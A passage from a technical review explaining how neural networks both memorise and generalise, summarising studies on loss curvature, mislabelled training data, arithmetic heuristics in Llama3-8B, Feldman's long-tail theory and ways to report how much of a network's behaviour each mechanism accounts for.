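Some later work assumes the connection between flatness and memorisation. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, labels every direction below a fixed curvature threshold as memorisation and every direction above it as generalisation. It finds that a training method mostly affects the directions above the threshold, but this can't confirm that the labels are right because the paper assumes them.

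### Curvature around a single example

The older approach keeps the examples separate and looks for those with unusually high curvature. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, change the input instead of the weights. They add or subtract a tiny amount h at every pixel of an image x, in a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, and measure how much the gradient of the loss changes:

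curvature(x) ∝ average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

The average covers ten random patterns and every epoch of training. The method requires one training run, whereas Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores required thousands.

The cosine similarity between the two measures was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These values are weaker evidence of a relationship than they seem, because the cosine similarity between lists of positive numbers is high even when the lists are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.75. A correlation, which subtracts the averages first, would have been more informative.

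A test with deliberately wrong labels is more convincing. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had a higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. With 10% wrong, this fell to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.4% scored by an existing method for finding label errors. In a network trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of identical images with different labels, a fault that Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed. No rule could give both labels to the same image, so the network had to memorise them.

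On CIFAR-100, the average curvature around the training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell. Garg and colleagues explain that once an image is on the correct side of the boundary between classes, further training mostly makes the network more confident, and a very confident answer hardly changes when the input changes slightly. The finished network can therefore look smooth around examples it has memorised thoroughly. To account for this, they average curvature over all epochs, which requires copies of the network saved during training.

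The method may not work on other kinds of model. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that average curvature over a dataset was a good indicator of whether an image generator had memorised its training data. But the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the generator would copy it.

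## Networks that do both

After Merullo and colleagues deleted the flat directions of their vision transformer, it gave most of the mislabelled images their true labels. The network must have contained enough information to classify those images correctly even while it was giving the wrong answers. It had both memorised and generalised on the same images.

### A wrong answer built on the right one

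Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, examined how this works in small transformers trained on two tasks. One was adding two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. The other was answering two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", with training sentences that gave each step separately. In both tasks, 5% of the training answers were wrong. The wrong sums differed from the right ones in every digit, so partly correct addition could not produce them.

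The trained models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also answered nearly all new questions correctly. Most of the measurements cover only the first digit of a sum or the name of the person. Early in training, the addition model gave the correct first digit even for the sums with wrong labels, reaching about 100% accuracy by step 4,000. It began to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

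The model kept adding after it learned the wrong labels. Du and colleagues applied its output layer to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered at that point. On sums with wrong labels, the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the wrong one about 100%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time, so the 50% is evidence that the model was adding.

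For the two-step questions, the researchers tested whether the stored answers depend on the intermediate step. They removed the directions in the activations that identify Adam's mentor. This substantially reduced the probability of the stored wrong answers, which wouldn't be expected if the network used a table linking each whole question to a name. The removal did even more damage to correct answers on new questions.

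They also found that the circuit for new questions was largely contained in the circuit for stored answers. This is weaker evidence because the model has only 32 attention heads and eight MLP blocks, so two circuits that each reproduce 99% of a behaviour would probably share many of these components anyway.

In the addition model, ablating the heads that read the thousands digits seriously impaired new sums and impaired stored answers less. Ablating the heads that read the hundreds digits impaired stored answers about as much but hardly affected new sums. Du and colleagues conclude that the model spreads each stored answer over many clues rather than looking it up with a single key. But a table that accepts approximate matches could also return the right answer with one clue missing, so this result does not rule out every kind of table.

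Single units show most clearly how a network can both memorise and generalise. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. Before it did so, one influential unit was strongly active for totals of 2,000–4,000 and 7,000–9,000. Afterwards the unit's pattern was nearly the same, but its activation on this one sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations, the model lost most of its memorised answers and got every new sum right. An analyst who described this unit from a sample of ordinary sums would call it a general feature and miss the exception.

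These were small models trained from scratch, and the results were similar whether 2% or 10% of the answers were wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse if the share of wrong answers gets much higher.

### Layers that do better than the output

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied image networks with much more label noise. They gave between 20% and 100% of the training images a random label and trained the networks without the usual safeguards against overfitting. Then they built a simple classifier on each layer. For each class, it finds the directions that cover 99% of the variation in the activations of training images with that label. It assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's activations.

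With one exception, at least one layer of each network gave significantly better test accuracy than the network's own output, even though the classifier used the same corrupted labels. The largest relative improvement for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was 119%, which would raise an accuracy of 20% to about 44%. When Ketha and Ramaswamy built the classifier with the true labels, the largest improvement rose to 229%.

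Some of this may come from the classifier. Suppose 80% of the images in ten classes get a random label. One random label in ten is correct, so 28% of the cats are still labelled "cat", as are 8% of the images in each other class. Cats remain the largest group under that label, and a method that summarises all the images under a label can average out much of the noise by itself. Running the same classifier on raw pixels, or on an untrained network, shows how much the trained layers contribute.

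In the reverse experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy could sometimes extract a high degree of memorisation from networks trained on true labels by building the classifier with random labels. The layers evidently keep enough detail about each image to support both memorisation and generalisation, and the final readout determines which one appears in the output.

### A rule with a table on top

In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyse this division mathematically. Each training input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule:

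y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

where w⋆ is a fixed list of weights that the learner has to discover. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", +1 or −1 at random. The learner does not know which labels are facts. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels.

Their main learner is kernel regression, which behaves like a very wide network with a fixed random first layer. It predicts

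f(x) = Σ w_i K(ρ_i)

where ρ_i is x · x_i / d, the similarity between x and training input x_i, and K is a function called the kernel. With many dimensions, two different inputs have a similarity close to 0, while an input's similarity to itself is about 1. Only two properties of the kernel then matter:

μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The value of μ₁ sets the strength of the linear part, which combines evidence from all the examples and can learn the rule. The value of μ⋆ sets the height of a spike at each training input. The spike for example i adds μ⋆²w_i to the prediction for that example and almost nothing to predictions for new inputs, so the spikes act as a lookup table added to the linear part.

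A penalty λ on the weights limits how closely the learner fits its training labels. If training minimises squared error, the best penalty for new inputs is

λ = max(μ₁²(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², 0)

A higher spike reduces the penalty needed, because an example with its own correction distorts the shared rule less. At one height the best penalty is zero, and the learner recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any learner of this type can. When 10% of the examples are facts, this happens when μ₁ is about 1.03 times μ⋆.

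Other kernels trade off recalling the facts against learning the rule. For the ReLU kernel, the ratio is 1.66. A calculation from these formulas shows that, at the best penalty, its spikes supply only 39% of the correction needed for each training label. For erf, a smoother S-shaped unit, the figure is 10%, so it fails to recall many more facts. If the spikes are too high, the learner recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. A purely linear model has no spikes and cannot both recall the facts and learn the rule.

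The network also learns the rule more slowly than an ideal learner would. With squared error, a hundred times as much data reduces its error on new inputs by a factor of ten, rather than a hundred. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the ideal rate and still store the facts.

They then tried an image version, in which cats and dogs followed a rule and 1,228 automobiles had random labels. They trained each network once, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties. At the penalty that gave the best test accuracy, a random two-layer network no longer reproduced many of the automobile labels, while a trained four-layer network still reproduced all of them. Automobiles look unlike cats and dogs, which probably makes it easier to separate the facts from the rule than in Du's sums, where the exceptions look like any other sum.

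### Stored clusters in medium-sized datasets

Henighan's toy network stored examples when the training set was small and features when it was large, with a disorderly regime in between. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), three members of the team, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan, concluded that much of this disorder came from training runs that had failed to find the best solution, rather than from both kinds of storage coexisting.

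After trying a range of learning rates, they found that memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the best solution switched abruptly to general features. With up to about 1,000 examples, the network stored each one separately. Beyond that, the examples overlapped too much for exact storage, and the network increasingly stored clusters of examples that shared features.

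A cluster is neither a single memorised example nor a general feature, so intermediate solutions exist even if the two extremes don't coexist in this network. The result also means that the earlier networks with 10,000 or more examples learned features even though memorising would have fitted their training data better. Anthropic expects such training failures to be much less common in realistic networks, which have more hidden dimensions, and asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

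### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Large language models are a harder case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In the circuit's later MLP layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

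Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, for example. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. If one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 has its score raised by all three.

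Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one such heuristic. When they ablated all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

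The bag of heuristics is not a lookup solution by the definitions used here. There are about 500,000 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative result, so each of the 3,200 units would have to cover more than 150 of them on average. A heuristic about results from 150 to 180 is a small general mechanism with a limited range, because it can also help with a subtraction that never occurred in training.

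The bag of heuristics also differs from a single rule. Like the bag, the rotation network adds up partial evidence, but each of its five frequencies contributes to every pair of numbers in the same way. Each heuristic applies only to some prompts, and is unreliable even on those. The prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant units than those it got right, but together these units gave the correct answer less support. A larger range of numbers would probably also need more heuristics, whereas the rule for addition stays the same.

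The researchers derived the categories from their own inspection of the units, and they count a unit as matching a heuristic when the overlap exceeds 0.6. Llama3-8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token, and a model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

### Facts that have no rule

A network can only memorise a person's birthday, because no general rule predicts it. Specifying one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits, so a thousand unrelated birthdays take about 8,500 bits. A code can save a little because some dates are slightly more common, but no method can otherwise shorten the list. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter, each birthday would need about four parameters.

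Several tests that indicate a problem in the addition task therefore give the same result here, even though the network works perfectly. Its description grows with every new fact, as with the years of treaties. Its accuracy on people missing from the training data is 1 in 365, and the memorisation score of each birthday is close to 1. If a network did much better on supposedly unseen people, the most likely explanation would be that their birthdays were in the training data.

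### When accuracy depends on stored examples

A birthday helps only with questions about one person. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that storing individual labels can also be necessary for the best accuracy on *new* examples. His argument has four premises:

1. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (species, viewpoints, backgrounds), and a substantial share of the data comes from rare ones.
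2. A learner can't reliably label a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it.
3. Learning the label of one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation.
4. If a subpopulation occurs only once in the training set, the learner cannot tell whether it is moderately rare, and so likely to come up again, or so rare that it hardly matters.

It follows that the learner should fit all the examples that occur once, including the useless ones.

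In a simplified version of one of Feldman's examples, 500 kinds of image each make up a thousandth of the data, and 500,000 kinds each make up a millionth. Every kind has one of two labels, with no pattern linking kinds to labels. A training set of 1,000 images will contain about 684 kinds exactly once. About 184 of these are from the more common group and cover 18% of future images. The other 500 cover only 0.05%, but a learner can't tell from the training set which kinds are in which group. A learner that stores all 684 labels has an error rate of 34% on new images, while one that guesses on those kinds has an error rate of 43%.

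Feldman proves a general version. A learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ₁ for each such example that it fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, n is the number of training examples, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The formula gives the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has occurred once. In the example above, this frequency is about 0.27/n.

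The conclusion holds only under certain conditions. If the data contain no subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, not fitting these examples adds negligible error, however many there are. A learner that knew the frequencies in advance could also skip the examples that aren't useful to fit. In the addition task, the second premise fails because the rule predicts pairs that the network has never seen. Noisy labels reduce the added error, making it proportional to how much more likely the observed label is to be right than any alternative. When a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, storing its label is unnecessary and can do harm.

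Arpit and colleagues had found that some training methods made it harder for networks to fit random labels without making them much worse on real ones, which suggested that memorisation was not necessary. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks must still have memorised many labels, because they fitted their real training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on test data.

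He also points to training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. In one study, it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. This training also adds noise, which could itself lower accuracy, but separate work found that the additional errors were mostly on unusual examples.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) set out to test the theory on language tasks for the first time. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the image and language results as support for the theory, but says it is unclear whether the theory's settings resemble more typical datasets. Another review, *SoK* (2023), notes that many memorised examples from the tail have no significant effect on any test example. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can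 Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways.

Feldman's case only partly fits the definition of memorisation used here, which requires that the stored answer not help with other inputs. A stored photograph of a rare bird does help, though only with a few similar photographs. Stating how many other inputs a component helps with is therefore more informative. The number is zero for a birthday, a handful for the rare bird, and perhaps hundreds for one of Llama's heuristics.

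### If understanding is compression

Freeborn's account of understanding seems to leave little room for useful memorisation. He holds that a system understands something if it contains a model of real patterns that allows reliable predictions. A pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorises has none.

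This is a reasonable account of understanding but a poor guide to what a network should store. In the example with 684 single images, storing a label takes at least one bit and saves one bit of corrections. Storing these labels therefore doesn't shorten a two-part code for the training set, although it reduces the error on new images by nine percentage points.

Storing labels shortens the prequential code, because a stored label helps to predict later images of the same kind. In the same example, a learner that stores each label the first time it sees a kind of image needs about 820 bits to encode the 1,000 labels, while one that waits until it has seen a kind twice needs about 950. Compression and storage therefore conflict less when the code measures prediction.

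### Reporting shares

An analyst can describe a mixed network by estimating how much each kind of solution contributes:

1. **Examples.** Find the share of training examples that the network gets right only because it stored them. Memorisation scores estimate this, and so does deleting the suspected storage, for instance with a curvature edit.
2. **Behaviour.** On inputs like those the network will receive in use, measure how much accuracy falls without the suspected storage, and separately how much it falls without the suspected rule.
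3. **Description length.** Count the bits needed to state the rule, and the bits needed to list the exceptions.
4. **Remainder.** Report whatever neither explanation covers, such as the 9% of important units that fit none of Nikankin's heuristics.

The three shares can differ greatly in size. Du's addition task has 38,000 correct training sums and 2,000 wrong ones. Identifying the wrong sums takes about 11,500 bits, and recording their answers takes another 24,600. The rule, the three-character program a+b, takes 24 bits.

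| Measure | Rule | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to new sums | nearly all | none |
| Training examples | 95% | 5% |
| Shortest description | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

The last row describes an ideal code for the task, not the network's actual weights. The shares for behaviour may add up to more than 100%, because the same computation can support both generalised and memorised answers. In Du's two-step task, for example, removing the intermediate result damaged both the correct answers and the stored wrong ones. The analyst should report that overlap as a separate figure.
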